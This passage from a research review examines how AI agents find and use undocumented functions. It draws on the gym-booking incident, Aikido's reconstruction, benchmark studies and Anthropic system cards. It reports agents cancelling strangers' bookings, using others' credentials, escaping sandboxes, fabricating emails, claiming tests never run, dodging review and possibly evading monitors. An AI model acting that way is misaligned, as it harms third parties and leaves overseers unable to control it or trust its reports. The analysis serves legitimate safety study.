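Many websites have no public description to compare with the code. A page on a modern site usually fetches its data from endpoints that the site's owner built for that page alone. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (Tham, Mac Gregor Garcia and Hahn, 2026) presents Unbrowse, a system that finds these endpoints for agents. Unbrowse opens a site in a browser, records the network traffic, discards advertising and other noise, and works out which endpoints return useful data and which parameters they take. It then writes this up as a skill and publishes it in a shared index. The user's credentials stay on the user's machine.

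Tham works for Unbrowse AI, which charges fees for searching the index and installing skills from it, so the paper's argument against ordinary browsing also promotes the company's product. Unbrowse answered queries in 950 milliseconds on average, against 3,404 for an automated browser. This comparison calls for particular caution because all 94 test sites were already in Unbrowse's index and it had stored the routes beforehand.

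It is easier to believe that such endpoints exist and that software can find them, since developers have long inspected web traffic in this way. The system published a route for 18 of 20 sites it had not seen before, usually within seconds. It checks only that a skill has the right form when publishing it and does not test the endpoint live, so at most 18 worked. The index held about 10,000 endpoints across more than 500 sites, or roughly 20 per site.

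Here the software discovers the endpoint by following a fixed procedure, so the model doesn't have to explore or keep trying. An agent that later installs the skill simply reads a manual written by someone other than the site's owner. After one discovery, many agents whose operators never looked for the endpoint can use it. Authorisation also becomes more complicated, because the agent's operator may approve of a call that the site's owner would refuse. Tham and colleagues concede that routes to sites that have not opted in "occupy a grey area".

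### Why the figures do not give a discovery rate

It is tempting to combine these results. Agents touched documentation in 56.7% of Gao and Chen's sessions and 35% of Shi and colleagues' servers had an inconsistent tool, so perhaps agents find something undocumented in about 20% of sessions. That calculation would be wrong, as becomes clear when discovery is split into steps. Suppose an agent works with a particular tool. Let U mean that the tool has an undocumented function, E that the agent encounters something that reveals it, and N that the model takes this in. Then:

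P(discovery) = P(U) × P(E given U) × P(N given U and E)

The audits provide evidence about P(U), but most of their headline figures also count broken promises and vague wording. The audits hardly matter for an agent with a general command line, because P(U) is close to 1 there.

Gao and Chen's figures do not estimate the second term. Their agents mostly opened project instructions and their own notes, which seldom describe a tool's functions in full. Manuals do not describe functions that exist only in code, and the log study did not cover discoveries made through error messages, source code or trial calls. The 20% figure could therefore be far too high or far too low. Neither kind of research covers the third term.

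Researchers could measure more of this by auditing the tools used in a set of real sessions, then searching the logs for every undocumented function the audit found. None of these studies did so. An easier method is to plant a function in a tool and see whether agents find it. This sets P(U) to 1, but the situation is artificial.

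## Tests in which agents could find an unlisted function

On 10 August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an AI agent had found two missing checks in a gym's booking system and exploited both. A security company then built an imitation of the system and ran the same model on it ten times. Both cases concern what an agent does with an unguarded function it can reach. Other researchers have run experiments on whether agents find such functions in the first place.

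### The gym-booking incident

Andrew Bird, a software developer from Melbourne, used OpenClaw as a personal assistant, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He found booking his morning workouts a chore and asked the agent to do it, according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*. The agent found a way around the gym site's booking limit and reserved classes months ahead. When Bird was fourth on a waitlist, he asked whether the agent could move him higher, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026). Although he had not asked it to remove anyone, the agent cancelled the place of the member at the top of the list, which moved Bird up to third.

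The agent volunteered this information in a message to Bird, quoted by Willison (2026). It said that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and added, "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1". Bird told it to reverse the cancellation, and it replied that it could not. According to Men's Fitness' *AI assistant hacked Australian gym*, the system apparently checked permissions when someone booked or joined a waitlist, but not when someone cancelled. The agent could therefore remove another member from the waitlist but not put them back, and that member would have had to rejoin at the end.

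It is less clear what the agent had read beforehand. ABC News worked from chat logs and screenshots that Bird supplied, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit, Cancels Other Users' Reservations* (2026). These are good evidence of what the agent told him, but they may not include every request it sent. The agent was evidently using the system's API, the interface through which the gym's own website sends requests to the server. The API used GraphQL, a format in which a single endpoint accepts many named operations. Cancelling a reservation is an ordinary operation that any member might need, and the agent could misuse it just by supplying the identifier of someone else's reservation.

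A manual would not have mentioned that the check was missing, because nobody had planned the omission. Without access to the server's code, an agent can find such a gap only by trying something that ought to fail. Here, the agent discovered the cancellation function by using it, so the attempt itself did the harm. A careful human tester would have created two accounts and tried to cancel one account's booking from the other, and so found the same flaw without affecting a stranger.

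The two functions also differ in how clearly they fall outside A, the set of authorised actions. Bird tried to undo the cancellation as soon as he learned of it, so he would presumably have refused if the agent had asked. The early bookings are harder to classify because they gave him what he wanted but broke a limit set by the gym. In Steinberger's voice-message story, the agent explained its steps only when he asked. Bird's agent was more forthcoming, but it told him too late to prevent the cancellation.

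Nearly everything known about the incident comes from Bird's side. A notice published the next day by the Australian Signals Directorate, ASD (2026), summarises the ABC report and adds no findings about the gym. Neither Anthropic nor the developer of the booking software had responded to requests for comment, according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*. Outsiders can't confirm the details without the server's records. But this kind of flaw is very plausible. TechRepublic points out that the missing ownership check matches the top entry in a 2023 list of API security risks from OWASP, a software-security organisation.

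### Aikido's reconstruction

Aikido Security, which sells security products, built a synthetic gym website with the same two flaws. The website limited bookings to the next seven days, but the server accepted requests for later dates. The server's cancelReservation operation did not check that the reservation belonged to the user cancelling it. Aikido completed ten conversations with an April 2026 build of OpenClaw running Opus 4.6, totalling 1,130 messages and tool calls. The model had its usual safety training, and Aikido left its extended thinking mode off.

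Ten runs are few, so the underlying rates are uncertain. The intervals below are exact 95% intervals calculated from the counts.

| Outcome | Runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agent booked beyond the seven-day limit | 9 of 10 | 55% to 100% |
| Agent did so after the first user message | 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% |
| Agent cancelled another member's booking | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |

The lower end of the first interval is the rate p at which nine or more bypasses in ten runs would occur 2.5% of the time. Solving 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰ = 0.025 gives p ≈ 0.555. The upper end is the rate at which nine or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time, so 1 − p¹⁰ = 0.025 and p ≈ 0.997. These intervals cover only chance variation between similar runs, not differences between prompts, models or websites.

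No prompt asked the model to exploit a vulnerability. But all ten opening prompts directed it to examine the site's API or backend, and several mentioned the seven-day limit while asking for regular bookings, according to The Hacker News. Aikido had therefore done part of the agent's discovery for it. It published no comparison with a plain request to book a class, so the nine bypasses don't show how often such a request would lead to a bypass. Bird's own case suggests that it can happen, but one incident that reached the news isn't enough to estimate a rate.

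The cancellations required more initiative, since a list of the API's operations would not show that one of them lacked an ownership check. In the first run, the agent cancelled a confirmed booking, and the system automatically gave the place to the first person on the waitlist. The agent then wrote, "I shouldn't have tested that on a real reservation. That's on me," and told the user that a real member had lost their spot. This suggests that the model did not think the website was a simulation, at least in that run. In both runs with a cancellation, the agent stopped on its own afterwards.

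Aikido also examined how consistent the model's choices were. At 16 sampled decision points, the most likely choice had an average probability of 96.38%, so the model was fairly predictable at any one point, given everything that had happened before it. But if an agent faced 16 such choices in a row, and each was independent, it would make the most likely choice every time in only about 55% of conversations (0.9638¹⁶ ≈ 0.55). An operator who knew the most likely choice at each step could still be wrong about how the conversation would end.

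Oliver Smith, the Aikido researcher, suggests two explanations for the behaviour. A model's safeguards may respond too strongly to explicit requests and too weakly to indirect ones, or the model may lose track of the ethical context over a long series of tool calls. The five runs in which the agent bypassed the limit after the first user message are some evidence that the second explanation is incomplete, unless the agent had already made many tool calls by then. Aikido could have tested the first explanation by asking the agent outright to remove another member's booking and comparing the results.

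Aikido also had a commercial and editorial interest in the outcome. In an earlier post on its website, *Why trying to secure OpenClaw is ridiculous*, the company predicted more hacks involving OpenClaw and advised people who value their data to organise their email by hand. This is a reason for someone independent to repeat the test, which should be fairly easy because Aikido has put material for the evaluation on GitHub. The repeat should use a current build, since OpenClaw had released 168 further versions by 25 August, according to The Hacker News.

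### Impossible tasks and computer use

Anthropic had recorded similar tendencies before it released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. The model's system card, the report that accompanies a new model, includes a test with tasks that the model cannot complete in the intended way. The model used a workaround in 50% of cases. When Anthropic added an instruction against workarounds, the rate fell to 23%.

This test removes some of the ambiguity in the gym case. An agent that works around an obstacle may reasonably believe that the operator would approve, but an explicit instruction against the workaround places it outside A. The reduction shows that the model often took account of the instruction, but the model still used a workaround in almost a quarter of the cases where the operator had ruled one out. This rate should not be applied to ordinary work, because most tasks have a legitimate solution,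 and an agent that finds it does not need a workaround.

The system card also covers computer use, in which a model operates programs through their graphical interface. Opus 4.6 was again over-eager, and this time changing the prompt did not help. According to TechRepublic's summary, the card includes a warning that the model sometimes took risky actions in coding and computer use without first asking permission. Anthropic acknowledged that such behaviour had increased but judged that this did not affect the decision to release the model. The card also includes incidents from use within the company.

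An operator therefore cannot assume that an instruction that works in one setting will work in another. Bird's agent sent requests to an API, which is more like coding than clicking through a website, so a clear rule against touching other members' bookings might have helped, but Aikido did not test one.

The same card reports that Opus 4.6 refused 0.04% of harmless requests in a difficult test set, compared with 0.83% for Opus 4.5 and 8.50% for Sonnet 4.5, another of Anthropic's models. These figures are compatible with the idea that training a model to refuse less made it more willing to use workarounds. However, the test contains only harmless requests, so it does not measure how the model treats a harmful step that nobody requested.

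*Gram* (2026) reports a more recent automated audit of Google's Gemini models in 17 simulated agent deployments that give the model an incentive to commit sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs, and many of these cases stemmed from "overeagerness", including excessive pursuit of the goal. *Gram* measured sabotage, whereas Anthropic counted Opus 4.6's workarounds on tasks that left the model no legitimate way to succeed, so the roughly twentyfold difference between the two rates does not show that Gemini is that much less likely to use a workaround.

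### Solutions that agents found and ignored

The tests above mostly record what agents did with an opening. Engländer and colleagues planted complete solutions in three existing test suites and recorded separately whether agents found them and whether they used them. The gap was widest in AppWorld, where gpt-oss-120b almost always saw the help text for the planted command but hardly ever called it. In the other two suites, Terminal-Bench (varied command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software), they put a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. They tested three models: gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning with additional training.

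| Test suite | Runs in which the agent found the solution | Runs in which it read, ran or called the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | at most 6.3% |

The right-hand column uses a generous measure, since it includes agents that opened the file and then disregarded it. Planting solutions raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench, but by only one percentage point on SWE-Bench Verified.

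Engländer and colleagues attribute the gap to agents' lack of "environmental curiosity", meaning that they fail to investigate unexpected but relevant information. An agent might also avoid the file because using it looks like cheating. Counting calls cannot distinguish these explanations, but the difference matters to operators. An agent that overlooks a function may start using it once a better model notices it, whereas one that declines to use it may go on declining.

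Three changes to the set-up increased use, which somewhat supports the curiosity explanation. The first was removing the file editor. On SWE-Bench Verified, agents with only a command line were more likely to investigate the solution they had found than agents that also had an editor. The researchers suspect that agents with an editor go straight to editing without looking around. If so, giving an agent narrow tools may reduce what it discovers and uses, even when it keeps a command line and R hardly changes.

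The second change was more reasoning. When gpt-oss-120b found a solution on Terminal-Bench, it used it in 17.65% of runs at the low reasoning setting, 36.68% at medium and 45.69% at high. Aikido's researchers expected that Claude would have refused more often in their test with thinking turned on. They may be right, but reasoning can also help an agent recognise how it could use an opening. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the function looks harmful, since interfering with another member's booking has a victim, unlike using a file of answers. Settling the question for the gym case would require repeating the test with thinking on.

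The third was an instruction to explore. Agents used the planted solutions most when the prompt required them to investigate every file they discovered before going on. That prompt also gave the best results on the original Terminal-Bench tasks. Developers who use such prompts to improve their agents' general performance may therefore also make them more likely to act on functions that the operator overlooked.

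Even a low rate per attempt makes a call much more likely over repeated attempts. The Command A model trained on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench called the AppWorld solution in 6.3% of single attempts, but it did so at least once in ten attempts on 41.5% of tasks. If every attempt on every task had the same independent 6.3% chance, the ten-attempt rate would be 1 − (1 − 0.063)¹⁰ ≈ 48%. The observed rate is a little lower because some tasks prompted the call more often than others. An operator who tests an agent once on each task could easily miss behaviour that appears within a few days of regular use.

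### Tools that agents never try

In Engländer and colleagues' experiments, agents could tell what they had found from the help text or the file name. Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), in *LOMEKWI*, studied a harder case in which agents have to work out that something is useful. Their first environment is a text game with n locked doors. Each time the agent examines a door, it gets a random key, which it may already have, and a fragment of one of several types. The agent can keep examining doors until it has every key, or it can combine two fragments of the right types into a machine that the instructions don't mention and that produces the key for any door.

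The game has a strict limit of 1.2(nHₙ + n) actions, rounded down, where n is the number of doors and Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The expression in brackets is the average number of actions needed to collect the keys by chance and use them. With ten doors, this average is about 39 and the limit is 47, so relying on chance is feasible but risky. An agent that builds the machine needs far fewer actions when there are only two types of fragment. By a rough count, it takes three examinations on average to obtain both types, one action to combine them and two actions per door, or about 24 in total.

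The researchers divide success into parts. C, "curiosity", is the probability that the agent gathers the right fragments. R, "recognition", is the probability that it builds the machine once it has them. (This R is a probability, not the set of reachable actions.) E, "efficiency", is the probability that it wins after building the machine, and G is the probability that it wins without building it. The overall success rate is then:

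S = C × R × E + G

This identity shows how an agent can win more often while discovering less. Suppose a weak model has C = 0.8, R = 0.5, E = 0.6 and G = 0.1. It builds the machine in 40% of games and wins 34%. A stronger model with C = 0.9, R = 0.2, E = 0.9 and G = 0.5 builds it in only 18% of games but wins 66%. A benchmark that reports only wins would not show that the stronger model builds the machine less often.

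Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues ran 180 games with each of three Claude models and several sizes of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. Larger models generally won more often, but Claude Opus 4.8 built the machine less often than the smaller Haiku 4.5, and the Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters built it less often than the one with 4 billion. The researchers attribute the difference to recognition, because the larger models were generally better at gathering fragments and at using the machine.

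A second environment tests this step on its own. The agent has to do a long division and can call between 4 and 20 tools, which have random letters for names and identical, uninformative descriptions. By design, one tool returns the correct answer and the others return "no result". In the actual episodes, however, the researchers made every tool return "no result". They then treated each tool in turn as the correct one and calculated how often the agent would have found it. "Recognition" in this environment is therefore essentially the share of the available tools that the agent tried.

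| Qwen3.5 model | Recognition, no hint | Recognition, told that one tool works | Success rate, no hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 29% | 42% | 46% |
| 4 billion | 10% | 28% | not stated |
| 9 billion | 5% | 24% | not stated |
| 27 billion | 2% | 60% | 88% |

Without a hint, the largest model called no tools in 154 of 180 episodes and solved 157 of the problems by hand, so it had little reason to explore. When told that exactly one tool could solve the problem, but not which one, the model averaged 5.6 tool calls per episode, up from 0.2. The hint apparently led it to try the tools even though it could still solve most of the problems by hand.

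This thirtyfold increase shows why the missing comparison in Aikido's test matters. A short remark about where to look can make a model that hardly explores try most of what is available, and Aikido's remark was that the agent should examine the API. Such a remark would probably also increase exploration in a booking system, though the size of the effect may differ greatly.

Agents also explore more when they can't complete a task the usual way. Without a hint, the smallest Qwen3.5 model tried more tools than the largest because it could rarely do the division itself. Similarly, a full class or a seven-day limit leaves an agent with no ordinary way to complete its task. Operators can probably expect most exploration where the documented method fails, and agents that do well on routine tasks may seem less inclined to explore than they are. Older Qwen models are a partial exception because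 their largest versions explored little even though they didn't do the arithmetic reliably.

The division experiment does not show that stronger models discover less in general. All the models had fewer than 35 billion parameters, and the researchers disabled thinking in the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. They also removed every clue that real tools provide, such as operation names like cancelReservation, which reveal much more than a random letter. The researchers suspect that recognition falls with size and then rises again, as it did for Qwen3.5 when they gave the hint.

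### Trial calls in a sandbox

Mao and colleagues studied deliberate exploration using Lightweight Tool Probing, a method that lets a model try out a set of tools before it receives any task. The model reads the public descriptions, proposes things to investigate, such as error conditions and changes of state, and makes trial calls in a sandbox that the researchers can reset. A program saves the raw responses. During later tasks, the harness adds up to three relevant excerpts to the prompt at each step.

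The test used 800 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, in which an agent must make a series of dependent tool calls. In the main run, saved responses raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate from 41.75% to 49.75%, while total text processed rose by only 9%. In three later pairs of runs, the average gain was 6.29 percentage points (95% interval 4.17 to 8.42). GLM-5.3 gained 4.50 points in the main comparison, and Qwen3.5-397B gained 1.63.

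The gain came from what the tools returned. When the researchers supplied the same trial calls without the responses, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did about as well as with no help. Responses from unrelated tools made no clear difference either. Calling functions at random, without proposing anything to investigate, still produced 83% of the gain. An agent can therefore learn useful facts about its tools from calls that serve no particular purpose, and an operator reading the log might find it hard to tell what the agent was looking for.

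In the main run, the saved responses turned 121 failures into successes but also turned 58 successes into failures. The researchers also trained four smaller models on successful runs, and three of them then did worse when they received saved responses during the test. With the responses, one of these three, Qwen3.5-9B, completed 22 tasks it had failed without them but failed 34 it had completed. The researchers suggest that these models had already learned much of the information, so the extra text mostly interfered.

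Mao and colleagues turn the stages they distinguish, from seeing a tool's documentation to using it correctly, into three failure rates:

- G₁ = 1 − P(the agent investigates a tool, given that it has seen the documentation)
- G₂ = 1 − P(it obtains usable evidence, given that it has investigated)
- G₃ = 1 − P(it uses the tool correctly, given usable evidence and an opportunity)

They do not estimate any of the three. Their scores measure how much of a task an agent completed, so the experiment shows that trial calls help, but not how often agents would make them unprompted.

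The agents also learned fairly innocent things, such as what format an identifier has or which call must come first, about tools that the harness had already listed. But the same procedure would reveal a missing ownership check if the sandbox had the same flaw, and a reset would undo any cancellation the agent made as a test. Bird's agent, however, ran its test on the live system. Operators who want agents to learn by trying could let them use a copy, but a copy is useful only if it has the same gaps as the original, and few users of a gym's website could obtain one.

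### From calls back to discoveries

A logged call proves that an agent used a function. If there is no call, the agent may never have noticed the function, may have noticed it but seen no benefit in using it, or may have decided that the operator would object.

Aikido's two cancellations in ten runs show why this ambiguity matters. If the agent considered other members' reservations only in those two runs, it acted every time it saw the opportunity. If it recognised the possibility in all ten runs, it held back in eight. Since P(use) = P(discovery) × P(use given discovery), both accounts give the same overall rate of 20%, but operators would need different precautions in each case. The first agent would become more dangerous as it got better at finding gaps, while the second already shows some restraint that an operator might be able to strengthen.

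Reading the agent's reasoning might help decide between them, but Aikido had turned extended thinking off. The agent could also be asked afterwards, but as in Steinberger's story, its answer may be a plausible reconstruction. Engländer and colleagues' log searches are more reliable for documented functions, but a missing check has no text to search for.

Researchers count the functions they planted, so a test can also miss unintended ones that an agent finds. Aikido counted two known flaws in 1,130 messages and tool calls. Neither count would include a third flaw that the agent came across, such as a way to read other members' contact details.

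## Developers' reports of agents at work

Companies that build agents also use them for their own work, on internal software that nobody set up as a test. Their staff can therefore come across functions that no researcher planted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes such observations. Late in training, Anthropic gave its staff successive versions of the model, which they used widely in Claude Code, mostly for ordinary engineering. The company asked them several times to report anything concerning or surprising.

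### Three shortcuts in internal use

In one case, the model used a feature of an internal tool in a clearly unsupported way. To do so, it had to set an environment variable whose name included the words `DO_NOT_USE_FOR_SOMETHING_ELSE_OR_YOU_WILL_BE_FIRED`, so it could hardly have missed the warning.

Anthropic does not say in the card how the model learned of the feature. It could have seen the variable's name in the tool's source code, a manual, an error message or a script where a colleague used it properly. The right fix depends on where the model saw the name. The tool's makers could reword an error message fairly easily, but if the name was in code that the model needs to read for its work, they would need a check that works even if the model disobeys instructions, such as a permission that only certain accounts hold.

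In another case, the model needed to search Anthropic's internal knowledge base but had no tool for it. It found a token for the workplace chat service Slack on the computer it was running on, and used curl to send its question to a Slack bot that answers questions about the knowledge base. The message appeared in a public channel under the user's name. This is a combined function, since the token, curl and the bot each do only part of the job. It closely resembles the way Steinberger's agent transcribed his voice message. An operator who had read only the list of tools would have concluded that the agent could not search the knowledge base.

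Whether the Slack message was authorised is debatable. Anthropic notes that the model had intentionally been given broad permissions on that computer, and the user presumably wanted the answer. But colleagues who saw the message had good reason to think the user had written it.

In a clearer case, a user asked the model to open a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a shared codebase, on GitHub, but the model was not logged in. It searched for a credential instead of asking the user to log in, and found a personal access token that someone had misplaced on an internal system. The model was aware that the token belonged to someone else and used it anyway. Opening a pull request is a documented function, so the agent discovered only an unguarded way to reach it. The user could authorize the pull request but not the use of another person's identity.

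Anthropic also lists two incidents that involve no undocumented function. In one, the model treated a process it had started as broken and stopped every process the user was running on that system. In the other, it destroyed a user's existing changes in a code repository. Manuals cover the commands for stopping processes and discarding changes, so these actions were in the documented set D. They were also in the reachable set R, but outside the authorised set A.

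### How Anthropic found the cases

Staff submitted hundreds of observations of all kinds. To find concerning behaviour that staff had not reported, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5 review a sample of about 10% of the new model's actions in Claude Code, then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to help analyse what Opus 4.5 flagged. The review found occasional similar incidents, such as aggressive searches for tokens and the use of overly broad permissions after narrower ones had failed. It found nothing more serious in the model's actions or written reasoning.

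Both methods miss some kinds of cases. Staff can report only what they notice, and they are less likely to report a shortcut that pleased them. Steinberger told his voice-message story as a success, and an employee who got a quick answer from the knowledge base might have seen the Slack case the same way. A message in a public channel is much easier to notice than a file that an agent opens and closes.

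The automated review could catch incidents that nobody had noticed, but it skipped about 90% of actions. If ten single-action incidents occurred and the sample was random, the chance of missing all ten would be about 35% (0.9¹⁰), even if the reviewing model recognised every incident in the sample. Shortcuts that combine functions are harder to catch because each step may look ordinary. If Anthropic sampled actions independently, the sample would include all three steps of a three-step shortcut only 0.1% of the time (0.1³), compared with 10% if it sampled whole sessions. This matters less if the reviewing model was also given what came before each sampled action.

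The reviewing model was also older than the model it reviewed. In a separate test, Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention when the prompt told it to. A clean result from an automated monitor is therefore weaker evidence than it would have been for an earlier model, though the test doesn't show that Opus 4.6 hid anything during ordinary work.

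None of this yields a rate of discovery. Let n be the number of occasions on which the model had an undocumented function within reach. The expected number of reported cases is then:

n × P(discovery) × P(use given discovery) × P(report given use)

Anthropic published examples but did not estimate any of these four quantities. Three cases could come from a model that seldom finds such functions and nearly always gets caught, or from one that finds them every day and seldom gets caught. If the model found a function but didn't use it, either method would have little to detect beyond a remark in the model's reasoning. Staff also used several unfinished versions of the model, and Anthropic later changed Claude Code to reduce the behaviour, so even a good estimate might not apply to the released product.

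### Planted shortcuts and improvised ones

The early reports prompted Anthropic to build new tests, including one for computer use. The researchers made each task impossible to complete as intended and planted an obviously unwanted shortcut, such as a hidden endpoint or credentials for getting past a login page. Opus 4.6 took the shortcuts slightly less often than Opus 4.5.

However, the model improvised workarounds more often than earlier models. When asked to forward an email that was not in the inbox, it sometimes wrote one from invented information and sent it. When asked to tag an issue in a repository that did not exist, it created the repository and an issue to tag. When a web page was broken, it frequently ran its own JavaScript or called an API that the site had exposed by accident, although its instructions limited it to the graphical interface. The researchers had not planned for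 the model to find these unguarded APIs.

Anthropic noticed the increase in improvisation because it counted any workaround that the user probably did not intend, as well as the planted shortcuts. Counting only the planted shortcuts would have suggested that Opus 4.6 was a small improvement. The broader measure depends more on the judgement of the person or model grading the transcripts.

In another of Anthropic's tests, which covers more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios, Opus 4.6 read files more carefully than its predecessor and was more cautious about destructive commands. It also occasionally spent too long exploring the surrounding code on simple tasks, which Anthropic treats as a small loss of efficiency. This may be a further problem for operators, because an agent that reads more code than it needs will come across more functions that the operator has not read about.

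### Rates for later models

Anthropic has released several stronger models since February 2026. The published rates of reckless or out-of-scope action measure very different things.

| Model | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Failures in a test of destructive actions | 25.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Failures in the same test | 8.2% |
| Mythos Preview | Failures in the same test | 0.8% |
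| Mythos 5 | Runs of a hacking test with unsanctioned actions that affected outsiders | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| Mythos 5.1 | Monitored completions in which the model worked around a safeguard | under 0.01% |

The first three figures appear in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which summarizes part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model that Anthropic withheld from general release because of its skill at hacking. Only these figures in the table can be compared directly, and they show a large improvement. But Opus 4.6's failure rate was already a third of its predecessor's when Anthropic's staff reported the stray tokens and the forbidden variable. A model can evidently become less destructive and still look for methods that nobody gave it. According to the summary, the final version of Mythos Preview also still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake.

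According to the same summary, Anthropic's automated audit found that Opus 4.6 and early versions of Mythos Preview did not disclose several of their destructive actions, but it found no such case in the final version. This is encouraging, although the finding covers only destructive actions, so an agent that borrows a token without breaking anything would not count.

The figure for Mythos 5 comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. Mythos 5 is a configuration of Anthropic's June model for vetted partners, and Fable 5 is the version for general use, with more safeguards. In the test, the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the test's intended scope that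 affected real people and organisations. The exact 95% interval for that rate is 10% to 36%. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and Fable 5's safeguards against hacking were off. The rate therefore applies to a model doing offensive work with few restraints, and would be a poor estimate for an assistant doing routine tasks such as booking gym classes.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives the lowest figure, below 0.01% of completions. Monitoring of the company's own use caught rare cases in which the model worked around safeguards on its actions to complete the user's task. A completion is a single output from the model, and an agent can produce hundreds in one session. If exactly 0.01% of completions were affected, and the cases were spread evenly, a session of 200 completions would have a 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰ ≈ 2% chance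 of containing one. The true share of sessions affected is probably lower than 2%, because the rate was below 0.01% and such cases may cluster, but it could still be much higher than 0.01%. The figure also excludes any cases the monitoring missed. Anthropic counts Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

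According to that card, an outside tester also found Mythos 5.1 using an unguarded function. The model exploited a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rates the incident as low in severity, but it still matters to a sandbox's operator because the model could take actions that the sandbox was supposed to prevent.

### Everyday failures of Mythos 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 presents five cases from day-to-day work that illustrate how the model falls short of human researchers:

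- It reported that a software release was healthy without checking enough.
- It claimed to have tested some work from end to end when it had not.
- It tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review.
- It risked disrupting a meeting because it did not check its memory, which contained a solution.
- It concluded that it had found a security problem from a test it had not run.

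Only the attempt to avoid review involves a shortcut like those in the Opus 4.6 card. The review process evidently treated code differently depending on who wrote it, and the model tried to exploit this. If the process didn't verify authorship, the model had found an unguarded function in an office procedure, which suggests that operators have to consider procedures as well as software when they assess what an agent can reach.

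The release, the end-to-end test and the security problem all concern what the agent told people. This matters because operators often learn about an undocumented function only from the agent's own account, and an agent that reports a test it never ran may also misreport how it completed a task. In the meeting case, the model didn't look up a solution it already had. Engländer and colleagues' agents similarly ignored useful files. Agents that go to great lengths to find a token can still overlook their own notes, so it is hard to predict from one episode what they will find in the next.

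Anthropic chose these cases to illustrate particular shortcomings, so their proportions reveal nothing about how common each failure is.

### Incidents that changed Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, reports no new concerning alignment properties and repeats an earlier judgement that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk. Six days later, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found the incidents in its own records, and the releases and audits up to July had not prepared it for them. In the September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after the incident disclosures.

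Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes incidents in which prompts told models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Internet access was therefore an undocumented capability that the operator's own instructions had ruled out. To find such incidents, Anthropic had an agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed a model could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts affected by the same mistake, which Anthropic noticed only in August, while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

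Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity. The wider search provides much stronger evidence than a 10% sample, at least for the kind of incident it was designed to find.

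Searching for undocumented functions this way would be much harder. Internet access leaves a recognisable trace, so a simple filter can reduce 481 million transcripts to a manageable number. An unlisted parameter in an internal tool has no standard form, and an operator who does not know about it can't write a filter for it. The first search also shows that a log review can fail because the reviewers were wrong about which sessions were at risk and so selected the wrong logs to read.

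The latest models seem somewhat improved. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced both on 9 November as configurations of one model. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports a lower tendency to leave the sandbox in controlled tests. According to the outline in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new card also has a section on whether the model will publish harmful content to public package registries, where developers download software. The previous card had no section with that title. Adding tests for newly discovered problems is sensible, but it means that tests tend to be added after incidents have happened.

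Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk of misalignment remains low, but describes such assessments as ultimately "a function of vibes". He means that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes an overall judgement about whether the model has crossed a threshold. He thinks this usually leads to good decisions.

A model may also behave better in a test because it recognises the test. For the 5.2 card, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examined each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, and criticises Anthropic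 for offering little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The percentages come from the audit, so they do not show that the improvement in the sandbox tests is illusory. However, they make reports from ordinary work more valuable, even though those reports do not provide rates.

### Whether models know they are crossing a line

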